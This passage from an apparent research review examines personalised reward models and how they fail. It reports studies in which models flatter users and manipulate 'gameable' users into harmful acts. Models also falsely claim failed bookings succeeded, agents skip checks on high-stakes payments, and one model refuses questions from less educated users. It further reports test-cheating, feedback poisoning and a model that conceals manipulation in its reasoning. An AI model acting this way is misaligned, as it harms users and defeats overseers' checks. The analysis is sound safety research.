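- **Query-level reward hacking:** the correlation among the candidates for one query is negative, so the reward model tends to pick worse ones.

On LaMP-5, a task of writing titles for research papers, the correlation was negative on 46% of queries with a pooled reward model and 37% with a separate model for each user. "Reward hacking" usually means exploiting flaws in a reward, for instance by flattering the user. These percentages are weak evidence of that, because a reward model that scored at random would have a negative correlation on half of all queries. But the pooled model's negative correlations averaged −0.26, compared with about −0.15 expected by chance with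 30 candidates, so some of the misranking seems to be systematic.

The full formula combines both failures. Let α be the share of users with collapse, β the share of the remaining users' queries with a negative correlation, and ρ₊ and ρ₋ the average positive and negative correlations. The average reward is then about

μ + (1 − α) · [(1 − β)ρ₊ − β|ρ₋|] · σ · c · √(ln N)

For the pooled model on LaMP-5, α = 0.17, β = 0.46, ρ₊ = 0.300 and ρ₋ = −0.261. The factor in front of σ is 0.83 × (0.162 − 0.120), or about 0.035, so selection achieves only 3.5% of the possible gain. The formula's predictions were within about 3% of the observed rewards on average, but this gives the formula limited support because Zhang and He measured the four quantities on the same queries and fitted the scale to the perfect selector's results.

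| Task | Reward model | Users with collapse | Queries with negative correlation | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper titles (LaMP-5) | Pooled | 17% | 46% | 4% |
| | Per-user | 7% | 37% | 9% |
| | Per-user, probabilistic | 0% | 22% | 31% |
| Product reviews | Pooled | 0% | 4% | 46% |
| | Per-user | 25% | 19% | 16% |
| | Per-user, probabilistic | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| Average of five tasks | Pooled | 11% | 31% | 20% |
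| | Per-user | 15% | 25% | 19% |
| | Per-user, probabilistic | 0% | 6% | 61% |

Zhang and He describe a trade-off in which per-user models capture more individual taste than pooled models but are less stable, failing for some users. The results for product reviews partly fit this description, since a quarter of users collapse under per-user models and none do under the pooled one. The results for paper titles do not fit it, because the pooled model fails more often in both ways. Averaged across the tasks, the pooled model also has more queries with a negative correlation than the per-user models.

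Collapse mostly affects users whose candidates all have similar true rewards. An ordinary model trained to minimise squared error can do well on such a user by always predicting the average. Zhang and He's remedy is a probabilistic reward model, which predicts both a mean m and a variance s² for each candidate. With true reward t, its loss is

½ ln s² + (t − m)² / (2s²)

The pull on the mean is proportional to (t − m)/s², so an error of 0.2 gives a pull of 20 when the variance is 0.01, but only 5 when it is 0.04. The model can assign a high variance to examples it can't fit, so that they distort its other predictions less. A second loss term trains it to separate the best candidates from one another. Selection uses only the mean, and Zhang and He found that also using the variance there didn't help.

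This remedy needs far more data than most users supply. Zhang and He chose the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories for each task, and every text a user had written provided true rewards for many generated candidates. On news headlines, picking the best of 30 with the probabilistic model gave a ROUGE score of 0.179, compared with about 0.128 for a random pick. With half of each user's data, the score fell to 0.141. With a tenth, it fell to 0.130, which was worse than the 0.134 from picking among only five candidates with the same amount of data.

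## Flattery and targeted manipulation

Best-of-N selection fails when scores predict a user's approval badly. Even accurate scores can favour sycophancy, because people may approve of a response for agreeing with them. A sycophantic response agrees with or praises the user when the situation calls for correction or qualification. There are reasons to expect more sycophancy when the reward differs by user.

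### From approval to agreement

A per-user reward model learns to predict which responses one person will prefer. People's preferences depend partly on whether a response agrees with them, so an accurate model will give higher scores to responses that match that person's opinions. A policy trained or steered by those scores will produce more of these responses. The person need not state any opinions, because their choices can reveal them. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, which proposes such a model, warns that specialising a language model to its users could reinforce their existing views through sycophancy.

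A pooled reward model is partly protected against flattery because people's opinions conflict. Suppose half of users believe a claim and half deny it, and everyone picks the response that shares their view 80% of the time. The pooled model gives asserting and denying the claim the same reward, while per-user models score asserting it 1.39 higher than denying it for each believer and 1.39 lower for each denier. If the starting model is equally likely to assert or deny the claim and the penalty weight β is 0.5, a policy trained on the per-user rewards asserts the claim to believers 94% of the time and to deniers 6% of the time.

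Now suppose the claim is false and users also care about accuracy. Believers pick the false answer 70% of the time and deniers pick it 10% of the time.

| Whose choices the model fits | Share who pick the false answer | Score gap in favour of the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| A believer's | 70% | +0.85 |
| A denier's | 10% | −2.20 |
| Everyone's, if half believe the claim | 40% | −0.41 |
| Everyone's, if 90% believe the claim | 64% | +0.58 |

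When users are evenly split over a false claim, their preferences for answers that agree with them largely cancel out in the pooled model. Their shared preference for accuracy remains, so even users who believe the claim get the correct answer, whereas a per-user model gives them the false one. Pooling does not protect against a misconception that most people share. In that case the pooled model already creates an echo chamber, and *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) argues that personalising merely replaces one chamber for everybody with a smaller one for each user.

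### Views stated in the prompt

A pooled reward model can also learn to favour agreement if users state their views in the prompt. Its input then includes both the view and the response, so it can learn to score responses higher for agreeing with the user, whichever side of a dispute the user takes.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Take a prompt x that expresses a false belief, and pair each response that endorses the belief with each response that corrects it. Their measure of bias is

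B(x) = average over these pairs of ln [P(endorsing response preferred) / P(correcting response preferred)]

If the Bradley-Terry model fits people's preferences exactly, endorsing responses get the higher average score if and only if B(x) is positive. The strength of each preference matters as well as its direction. Suppose people prefer the endorsing response 60% of the time on nine pairs out of ten, and the correcting response 99% of the time on the tenth. Then B(x) is about −0.09, and correcting responses get the higher average score.

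When B(x) is positive, even weak optimisation makes the policy more sycophantic on that prompt. Under strong optimisation, a few responses with very high scores, rather than the sign of B(x), can determine whether sycophancy rises or falls. The change also depends on p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the starting model endorses the belief, so a model that rarely makes the error has little sycophancy to amplify.

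Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing responses scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-N selection became more sycophantic on those prompts as N grew, and less sycophantic on the rest.

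A per-user reward can add to this by favouring a user's opinion even when the prompt doesn't mention it, and by learning from the user's own choices, often between answers to questions they wrote. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that having users judge answers to their own questions produces more sycophantic rewards than independent labelling does. They reason that a user with a false belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it, while an independent labeller may not hold the belief.

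### How much people prefer agreement

The second step of the argument, that people approve more of responses that agree with them, has only modest support in existing preference data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used a language model to grade responses on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation of the user's claims. The share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF (a dataset in which crowdworkers choose the more helpful response), 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment.

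Training can amplify a small preference, as with the 60/40 split over short answers. In HH-RLHF, when one response was more agreeable than the other, it won 59% of the time. If nothing else affected the reward, training with β = 0.1 would move a policy from even odds to about 35 to 1 in favour of agreeing. But other qualities also affect the reward, and agreement is often appropriate, since much of the preference for agreeable responses concerned claims that were true.

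The datasets differ most in cases where agreement is wrong. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, preferred responses were more agreeable by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, but less agreeable by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the setting matters, because Chatbot Arena voters may pick whatever they personally like, while Community Alignment annotators may judge with values more explicitly in mind. A personalised reward model trained on ordinary use would learn from choices more like those in Chatbot Arena. The preference for validation was also stronger in conversations where the user seemed closed to disagreement, so a per-user reward might favour agreement most for the users least open to correction.

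Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a clearer effect in two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model for eight rounds. In the other, participants read a single response to an invented conflict in which most people thought the user was in the wrong. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. In the live conversations, those who talked to the sycophantic model also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. A reward model trained on these quality ratings would favour sycophantic responses despite this effect on users' relationships.

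More flattery does not always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 Americans each discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an ordinary version without special instructions, one told to put accuracy before agreement, and two told to be sycophantic. Participants rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one, which was already quite agreeable. They were less satisfied with the accuracy version, giving it 3.76 out of five, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, however, the accuracy version's final answer was correct 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary one. The instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so participants may have disliked the accuracy version's manner more than its disagreement.

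*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared responses ranging from critical to "hyper-sycophantic" and found that ratings rose from critical to neutral or affirmative responses, then dropped once the responses became sycophantic. Perceived warmth generally peaked at the affirmative level, where responses offered validation but stayed balanced. A reward model that captured this drop would limit flattery, but a single linear weight on agreement, like one on length, would push the policy past the level the user likes best.

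These results are averages, and people who dislike flattery could benefit from a per-user reward. A pooled reward that gives agreement a higher score does so for them too, but a per-user model trained on their own choices would score it lower.

The argument first assumes that the reward learns what one person approves of, which is also uncertain. Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from per-user terms on real preference data, and a model that has learned nothing about a person can't target their opinions. But opinions on politics or religion may be easier to learn than tastes in chatbot responses. VISTA predicted people's survey answers better from their own values than from a stranger's, and a written profile can state what the user believes.

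### Profiles and memory in the prompt

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how information about the user changes a model's answers. They built SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages containing factual, moral and personal claims, each written to get a model to agree with a particular invented persona. Fourteen models answered each message with different material placed before it, and a grader flagged answers that failed to challenge a claim needing correction. The table compares each condition with a baseline that had no added material.

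| Material placed before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the same persona | +6.97 points |
| Profile of a different persona | Little change |
| Long conversation about science, mathematics and coding | −1.45 points |
| Long conversations that include a persona's, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| Matching profile, then the technical conversation | +2.42 points |
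| Matching profile, then the same persona's conversation | +3.53 points |

The different-persona condition works like a shuffled-user test. Since another persona's profile made little difference, the 6.97 points must come from information about the particular persona. The effect was positive for every model but ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Unlike profiles, conversations increased agreement even when they came from another persona. Each message targeted the persona in the matching profile, and real profiles are often less relevant to the question, so 6.97 points is not an estimate of the effect in ordinary use.

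Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real people's histories. Thirty-eight American students used a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. Five models then received each student's conversations, or a memory profile distilled from them, and answered ten requests for personal advice adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

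Memory profiles raised the rate of sycophantic answers by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, while the full conversations raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise, which may explain part of the difference. For Llama 4 Scout, conversations raised the rate by 25 points and profiles had no significant effect. Neither had a significant effect on GPT-5.1. Artificial conversations containing nothing about the student also raised the rate by 5 to 15 points for three of the models, so some of the increase does not depend on information about the user.

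Matching a user's opinions does seem to require information about the user. The students also rated how closely explanations of political topics reflected their views. Giving a model their conversations made no significant difference on average. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, its explanations were rated a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views, on a four-point scale, than when it could infer nothing.

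Both experiments changed the policy's context but not its reward. They measure how a trained model responds to information about a user, not what it would learn if that user's approval set its reward. The two effects could add up, since a policy trained on per-user scores also needs information about the user. Memory can also affect tasks unrelated to what it records.

In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed the reward, but in the same way for every user. They chose 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had Claude Opus write two grading rubrics for each, one favouring the value and one favouring its opposite. The prompt for writing the rubrics did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for supportiveness included an instruction to favour responses that validate the user's views. They then trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model for 1,000 steps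 on scores from a judge using one rubric. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with rubrics that favoured a value and 36.9% with rubrics that favoured its opposite, a gap of 3 percentage points, up from 0.3 at step 10.

The researchers chose those 20 values because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. Still, P-GenRM generates weighted criteria for each user and question. If a user's past choices suggest that they want support, it could generate a rubric much like the one for supportiveness, and a policy trained on scores from that rubric could learn to validate that user.

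### Training on simulated users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing the whole argument in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, to get positive feedback from simulated users. Another language model played each user and judged the responses. They used a repeated form of Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from individual responses marked good or bad, much like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the updated policy talked to users again and trained on their new feedback.

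| Setting | What earned positive feedback | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the behaviour and leave out its dangers |
| Booking assistance | Not hearing that a booking had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Action advice | A pleasant experience after a harmful action | To play down the harms so that the user would act |
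| Political questions | Agreement with the user's politics | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

In these first runs, harmful tactics could win positive feedback from every user. The policy learned these tactics within a few rounds, although it had rarely used most of them before. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Williams and colleagues then made only a small share of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that these harmful tactics could win their approval. The users' background descriptions suggested that the gameable ones were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. When just 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the descriptions didn't say that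 the gameable users were gullible.

A simple example shows why a small share of gameable users is enough for a policy to learn targeted manipulation. Suppose 2% of users are gameable. Harmful encouragement earns +1 from them and −1 from everyone else, and sound advice earns the opposite. A policy that treats everyone alike earns 0.96 on average by giving sound advice and −0.96 by giving harmful encouragement. A policy that can tell the two groups apart earns 1 by giving harmful encouragement only to the gameable users. The average gain is only 0.04, but targeting loses no reward from the other 98%, so training still favours it.

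The reward in this experiment was in effect already r(x, y, u), because the same answer earned different feedback from different users. The policy had no user ID or learned vector and inferred the kind of user from the conversation. A personalised system would supply that information directly. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to get worse with models adapted to individual users. They also note that paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it.

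They tried mixing standard safety data into training, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. They also used GPT-4o Mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in therapy talk and political questions the policy still learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that the filter let through. In booking assistance, the filter stopped the policy from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the policy learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

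Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. Scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks often barely changed after training, and when 2% of users were gameable, they did not differ from the original model's. Adding safety data improved the scores even where the harmful behaviour remained. When a trained model was asked to reason before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so reading its reasoning would not reliably expose the manipulation either.

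No real people took part, and the researchers call the feedback in the action advice environment unrealistic. The feedback came straight from the simulator rather than from a learned reward model, which would have to detect a user's weakness from a handful of choices. The 2% result shows that a policy can learn to target users if some people reliably reward harmful answers and the policy can identify them from the conversation. How many real users would reliably reward such answers is unknown.

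*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) finds that safety training can increase or reduce harmful behaviour, depending on the design of the training environment. On political questions, the reward from simulated users mostly tracked how well a response matched their beliefs. With simulated users who wanted encouragement, hedging and deflection lowered the reward and asking questions raised it, so the policy partly learned a manner of speaking. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences in three tasks, including sales and social media. Small gains in success came with sharp increases in deception and disinformation. Because these audiences were groups, the result suggests that optimising for approval can cause deception even without targeting individuals.

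### Feedback from real users

Developers have trained models on real users' approval, though with one reward for everyone. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which of Meta AI's messages would receive a heart reaction, then used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the policy with the largest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, and a policy with a third of that weight received 9.7% more. Their tone became more positive and bubbly, while scores for helpfulness and safety fell. With too much weight on hearts, the policy learned to end its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, because users seldom give them hearts.

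*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a similar problem with predicting thumbs-up ratings. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, so the predictor gave flattery higher scores. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using its predictions as a direct reward and kept them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate responses.

A per-user version could in principle learn which people dislike the farewells. But only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart, and at that rate a user would have to read about 15,000 messages to give 15. A developer would need more frequent signals, such as whether the user continues the conversation, which are even weaker evidence of whether an answer was right.

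The best-known case in a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The feedback was pooled across users, so the case shows that users' approval can make a model sycophantic without any per-user reward. OpenAI also saw memory worsen the sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

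The update had done well in OpenAI's usual checks, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also promised more personalisation, including a choice of default personalities, because a single default could not suit 500 million weekly users. The same person may well choose a blunt personality in advance and give a thumbs-up moments after a compliment, and these are different kinds of evidence about what that person wants.

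A trial like OpenAI's would be even less likely to catch targeted manipulation, because it compares average approval between two versions of a model. If an update raised approval from 50% to 90% among 2% of users by encouraging their worst ideas, and changed nothing for anyone else, average approval would rise by 0.8 points and the update would look like a slight improvement.

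## Different answers for different users, and users who exploit them

Two users who compare the answers they get may notice a difference that average approval doesn't show. Personalised systems are meant to vary their answers, so stable behaviour means only that certain things stay the same when the user, the date, the task or the user's description of themselves changes.

| What changes | Stable behaviour | Failure |
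|---|---|---|
| The user | Two students submit the same faulty proof, and both learn that it is wrong | One learns this and the other gets praise |
| Time, for one user | The user gets the kind of answer they like now | The user still gets the kind they liked last year |
| The task | A request for kindness after a bereavement affects condolences but not code reviews | The reviews become lenient too |
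| Who the user claims to be | A claim to be a doctor changes the vocabulary but not the facts | The stated safe dose changes as well |

### One question, three users

Suppose three people ask whether they can run a petrol generator in the garage with the door open. An engineer gets two paragraphs on how carbon monoxide builds up in a partly enclosed space. Someone whose profile lists a preference for short answers gets "No, the fumes can kill you. Run it outside, far from doors and windows." A third person, who has often rejected answers with warnings, gets "Yes, as long as the door stays open."

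The engineer's answer and the brief one differ in manner, such as length, tone and vocabulary. The third person's answer differs in standard, meaning what the system counts as true, good enough or permitted. Swapping the answers is one way to tell manner from standard. The engineer would find the brief answer thin, and the person who likes brevity would find the long one tedious, but both would still keep the generator outside. Either of them would be in danger if they followed the third person's "yes".

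This is why people who compare answers object to only some of the differences. People are used to doctors talking differently to colleagues and to children. But if the system tells one user that the generator is safe in the garage and tells another that it isn't, it has misled one of them. If users get different grades or permissions, those treated more strictly can reasonably call it unfair.

Answers with different content can still follow the same standard. If the third person owned a battery power station, which gives off no fumes, "yes" would be correct by the same rule. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, distinguish adapting to a user's preferred style, to facts about the user, and to the user's values. Style mostly affects how an answer is expressed, and facts about the user can change the answer without changing the standard. Values are harder to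 handle because they should influence advice on which life insurance to buy, but a person's ideology can also affect what they accept as true. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants with memory, distinguishes by task: a remembered preference should not influence the answer to a question of objective fact, however useful it is elsewhere.

A preference about style can still lower the standard of answers. Cahyono (*Remembered as Brief*, 2026) gave five models 100 everyday questions, along with remembered facts that created a risk for the user. For example, a user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator out of the rain. With only such facts in memory, 4% to 16% of answers left out something critical, depending on the model. Adding a line to memory saying that the user prefers short, simple answers raised this to between 12% and 64%. At least 78% of the incomplete answers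 gave no hint that anything was missing.

Short answers can be complete. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had the 64% rate, included the warning about the generator's distance from the house in a 23-word answer. The omission counts are conservative, because two language models graded each answer and an omission counted only if both found it.

### Worse answers for some users

Answer quality can differ between users even when nobody has tried to personalise the answers. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short biographies before multiple-choice questions. On a test of common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B were all less accurate when the biography described a less educated person or a non-native English speaker than with no biography. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated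 foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a biography. In some refusals, it told the user that the question was outside their experience, though it answered the same question correctly for other users.

These models are now more than two years old, and the researchers acknowledge that their invented biographies were stereotyped, which may exaggerate the effect. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) found a smaller effect in newer models without using biographies. They took real Chinese prompts for writing tasks, had a language model translate them into English at different levels of fluency, and gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models. They scored aspects of fluency, such as vocabulary and organisation, from 1 to 4. Each extra point on one aspect raised the quality of the response by 0.04 to 0.14 on a five-point scale.

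The models did not copy spelling mistakes, but they mirrored weak vocabulary and organisation, which does not serve someone who wants help with their English. Some of the gap may be due to information missing from the prompts, because the researchers also varied how fully a prompt developed its ideas.

A per-user reward could widen such gaps even if the training data contained no prejudice. Suppose an expert picks the correct answer over a plausible wrong one 90% of the time, while a novice can't tell them apart and picks each half the time. The starting model answers correctly 80% of the time, and the penalty weight β is 1.

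| Reward | Score gap in favour of the correct answer | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's own | 2.20 | 97% |
| The novice's own | 0 | 80% |
| Pooled | 0.85 | 90% for both |

Pooling feedback across users helps novices because the pooled reward includes experts' judgement. With per-user rewards, novices get the least reliable answers, even though they are the least able to check them.

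### Preferences carried into other tasks

A preference that a user states in one task can also affect unrelated ones. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, tested this with agents, language models that use tools to carry out tasks. The agents first did minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session with this note in memory, the researchers gave the agent a simulated task with much higher stakes, such as a $1.2 million payment run that included an unverified account.

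Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in under 1% of runs. With a note, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the kind of task. The agents also skipped checks they could have run on their own, although the user had only asked them to stop interrupting.

Part of the problem is how agents write notes. One of Sonnet 4.6's notes recorded that the user does not want to confirm actions such as deletions, and ended "Just proceed." A language model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the instruction behind them. But accurate records don't solve the problem, because the two models still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of runs when they received the original conversation instead of a note.

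In another experiment, users' requests about tone also changed how strictly the models judged work. Some users described a painful event and asked for kindness, and the models wrote notes about it. In later sessions, Sonnet 4.6 missed the errors in 29% of the user's incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22%, and preferred the user's poem to a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%. Other users complained that uncritical feedback had hurt them. With notes from those conversations, Opus 4.7 reported flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. Two students with the same proof could therefore get different verdicts because of what each had told the assistant in earlier conversations.

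Five of the six models in the study belong to the Claude family, and Liang and colleagues designed the high-stakes tasks to provoke failures, so these rates don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use. There is also no simple trend as models improve. In a third experiment, agents correctly updated some outdated software tests, took notes, and then faced tasks they could pass only by breaking the specification. Notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but raised the stronger Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%.

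These experiments changed the agents' memory, not their reward. A personalised reward model can make the same mistake, because most methods use one representation of the user for every task. Suppose a reward basis has one function for accuracy and another for warmth. In reply to a faulty proof, a correction scores 2 on accuracy and 0 on warmth, while praise scores 0 and 2. For a user with weights of 1 on accuracy and 0.5 on warmth, the correction totals 2 and praise totals 1. If the user then spends a month choosing warm replies about a bereavement, the weight on warmth might rise to 1.5. Praise for the faulty proof would then total 3, while the correction would still total 2.

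To avoid this, the model has to learn where each preference applies, which current language models do badly. *PairPref* (2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations, each with a preference that should guide the answer in one situation but not the other. Eight models applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs, and answered both situations appropriately in only 4% to 18%.

### Outdated preferences

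A stored preference can also go out of date. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks, before and after events the participants had planned. For each event, participants rated six preferences they thought it might affect. After 17.5% of 470 events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

The researchers then generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. One user enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, then prefers direct frameworks. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. A model has to pick the reply that suits her now from five options, one of which suits her old preference.

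All 25 models chose the outdated reply more often than they would have if their errors were evenly spread. On average, it made up 29% of wrong answers, compared with an expected 25%, though the share rose to 48% in a version with shorter histories. Accuracy was only 2.7 points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones, so the models had trouble with both. The best model was right 52.8% of the time, partly because the benchmark includes only questions that five other models got wrong without the history.

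Newer models also struggled. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon did no better when they received only the relevant conversations, so a failure to find the evidence can't explain their errors. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 points, respectively. But in real life it may often be right not to infer a change, since most events in the survey did not change people's preferences by the researchers' measure, and it would be safer to ask the user.

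A reward model with an outdated representation of a user scores responses by a taste the user no longer has. Giving less weight to old choices would help, but it would worsen the shortage of data per person. If each choice counts 10% less than the next one, a user's entire history never counts for more than ten choices at full weight. Much of the discarded information would still be valid. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) traced 1,554 lasting interests in real users' online activity and found that people kept returning to 77% of them, while 13% faded.

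Users may also think a system has got worse when their own standards have risen, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out. If a user becomes pickier about everything, this doesn't affect which of two responses they prefer, but they give fewer thumbs-up ratings, which looks like a decline in quality.

### What users gain by misreporting

When answers depend on who is asking, users have a reason to misrepresent themselves. If the profile affects only the style of answers, lying achieves little, because someone who falsely claims to like short answers just gets short answers. Lying can help when the profile also affects how accurate the answers are or what information the system gives. In the tests by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, a less educated person would have got more accurate answers by claiming to have a degree. Other users might falsely claim a profession to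 get information that the system withholds from the public, and the system usually can't check such claims.

A user can also shape a profile gradually, for instance by repeatedly objecting to criticism in the hope of lenient marks. The kindness notes in *The Memory Trap* slightly raised Opus 4.7's grades for flawed olympiad proofs, by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 3. A lenient mark is useful mainly when someone else relies on it, such as an admissions office, and it harms a student who wants to learn.

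Under a pooled reward, users compete over a single standard and can gain by exaggerating their preferences. Suppose three people want answers of 100, 200 and 600 words, and the system writes answers of the average requested length, 300 words. If the person who wants 200 words asks for zero, the average falls to about 233, which is closer to what they want.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem for k labellers, each with a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. A method is strategyproof if no labeller can do better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Two existing methods for learning from diverse preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single strategic labeller can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

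In the worst case, strategyproof methods achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, where k is the number of labellers. With 100 labellers, that is 1%. The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one fixed labeller or always choose between the same two options.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that the policy can reach any combination of feature values within given ranges. They then use a median. In the example, the median request is 200 words. The person who wants 600 can't raise the median by asking for 1,000, and could only lower it by asking for less than 200. Their method takes the median of the labellers' weights on each feature and allows for errors in estimating those weights. Labellers can still gain slightly by misreporting, but the possible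 gain shrinks as each labeller judges more pairs.

They don't consider a separate reward for each user, but the simplest case is one where a user's choices affect only their own reward and the policy only maximises that reward. The user then does best by choosing honestly, because dishonest choices would make the policy pursue something they want less.

Users again gain from exaggerating their preferences when something pulls the answers away from their taste, such as the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If a user picks the short answer 60% of the time and the starting model writes short and long answers equally often, then with β = 1, honest choices lead to short answers 60% of the time. If the user instead picks the short answer 99% of the time, the gap in fitted reward between short and long answers rises from 0.41 to 4.60, and 99% of the answers are short. Methods that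 pull each user's weights towards the average create the same incentive, and any standard that the developer applies to everyone gives users who want to escape it a reason to exaggerate.

### Feedback that changes the model for others

One user's feedback can change other people's answers through the shared parts of the model. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied this in ordinary pooled training in *LLM Hypnosis*. They simulated a user who could only write prompts and rate the model's replies. This user could get the model to repeat falsehoods in other contexts, after its next round of training, by approving selected false replies. The same approach could make the model write insecure code.

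To find an upper limit on the effect, the researchers put false claims directly into 10% of 2,000 training examples. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice tests. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would have missed the problem.

The main experiments used a seven-billion-parameter model, and one person would rarely supply a tenth of a large company's feedback. But Hillel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share of the data. If so, having many honest users protects a model less than it seems to.

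Whether per-user terms keep one person's strange feedback out of the population term depends on how training separates the two. Suppose each user's choices determine the sum of the population term and that user's departure from it. If training penalises the square of each departure, the population term settles at the average of all users' tastes, and an extreme user shifts it as much as they would if everyone's feedback were pooled. If training penalises the absolute size of each departure instead, the population term settles at the median, which one user can hardly move.

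*LoRe* counts every user equally in training, which limits one account among 1,000 to 0.1% of the total weight, but a person can open many accounts. P-GenRM gives similar users' preferences as much weight as the user's own, so a set of accounts that imitates one group could influence that group's answers specifically. Filtering out extreme feedback would reduce these risks, but it would also remove feedback from honest users with unusual tastes, who have the most to gain from personalisation.

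## Keeping some standards the same for everyone

Even strong supporters of personalisation want some standards to apply to all users, but they disagree about which standards and who should choose them.

### How much should depend on the user

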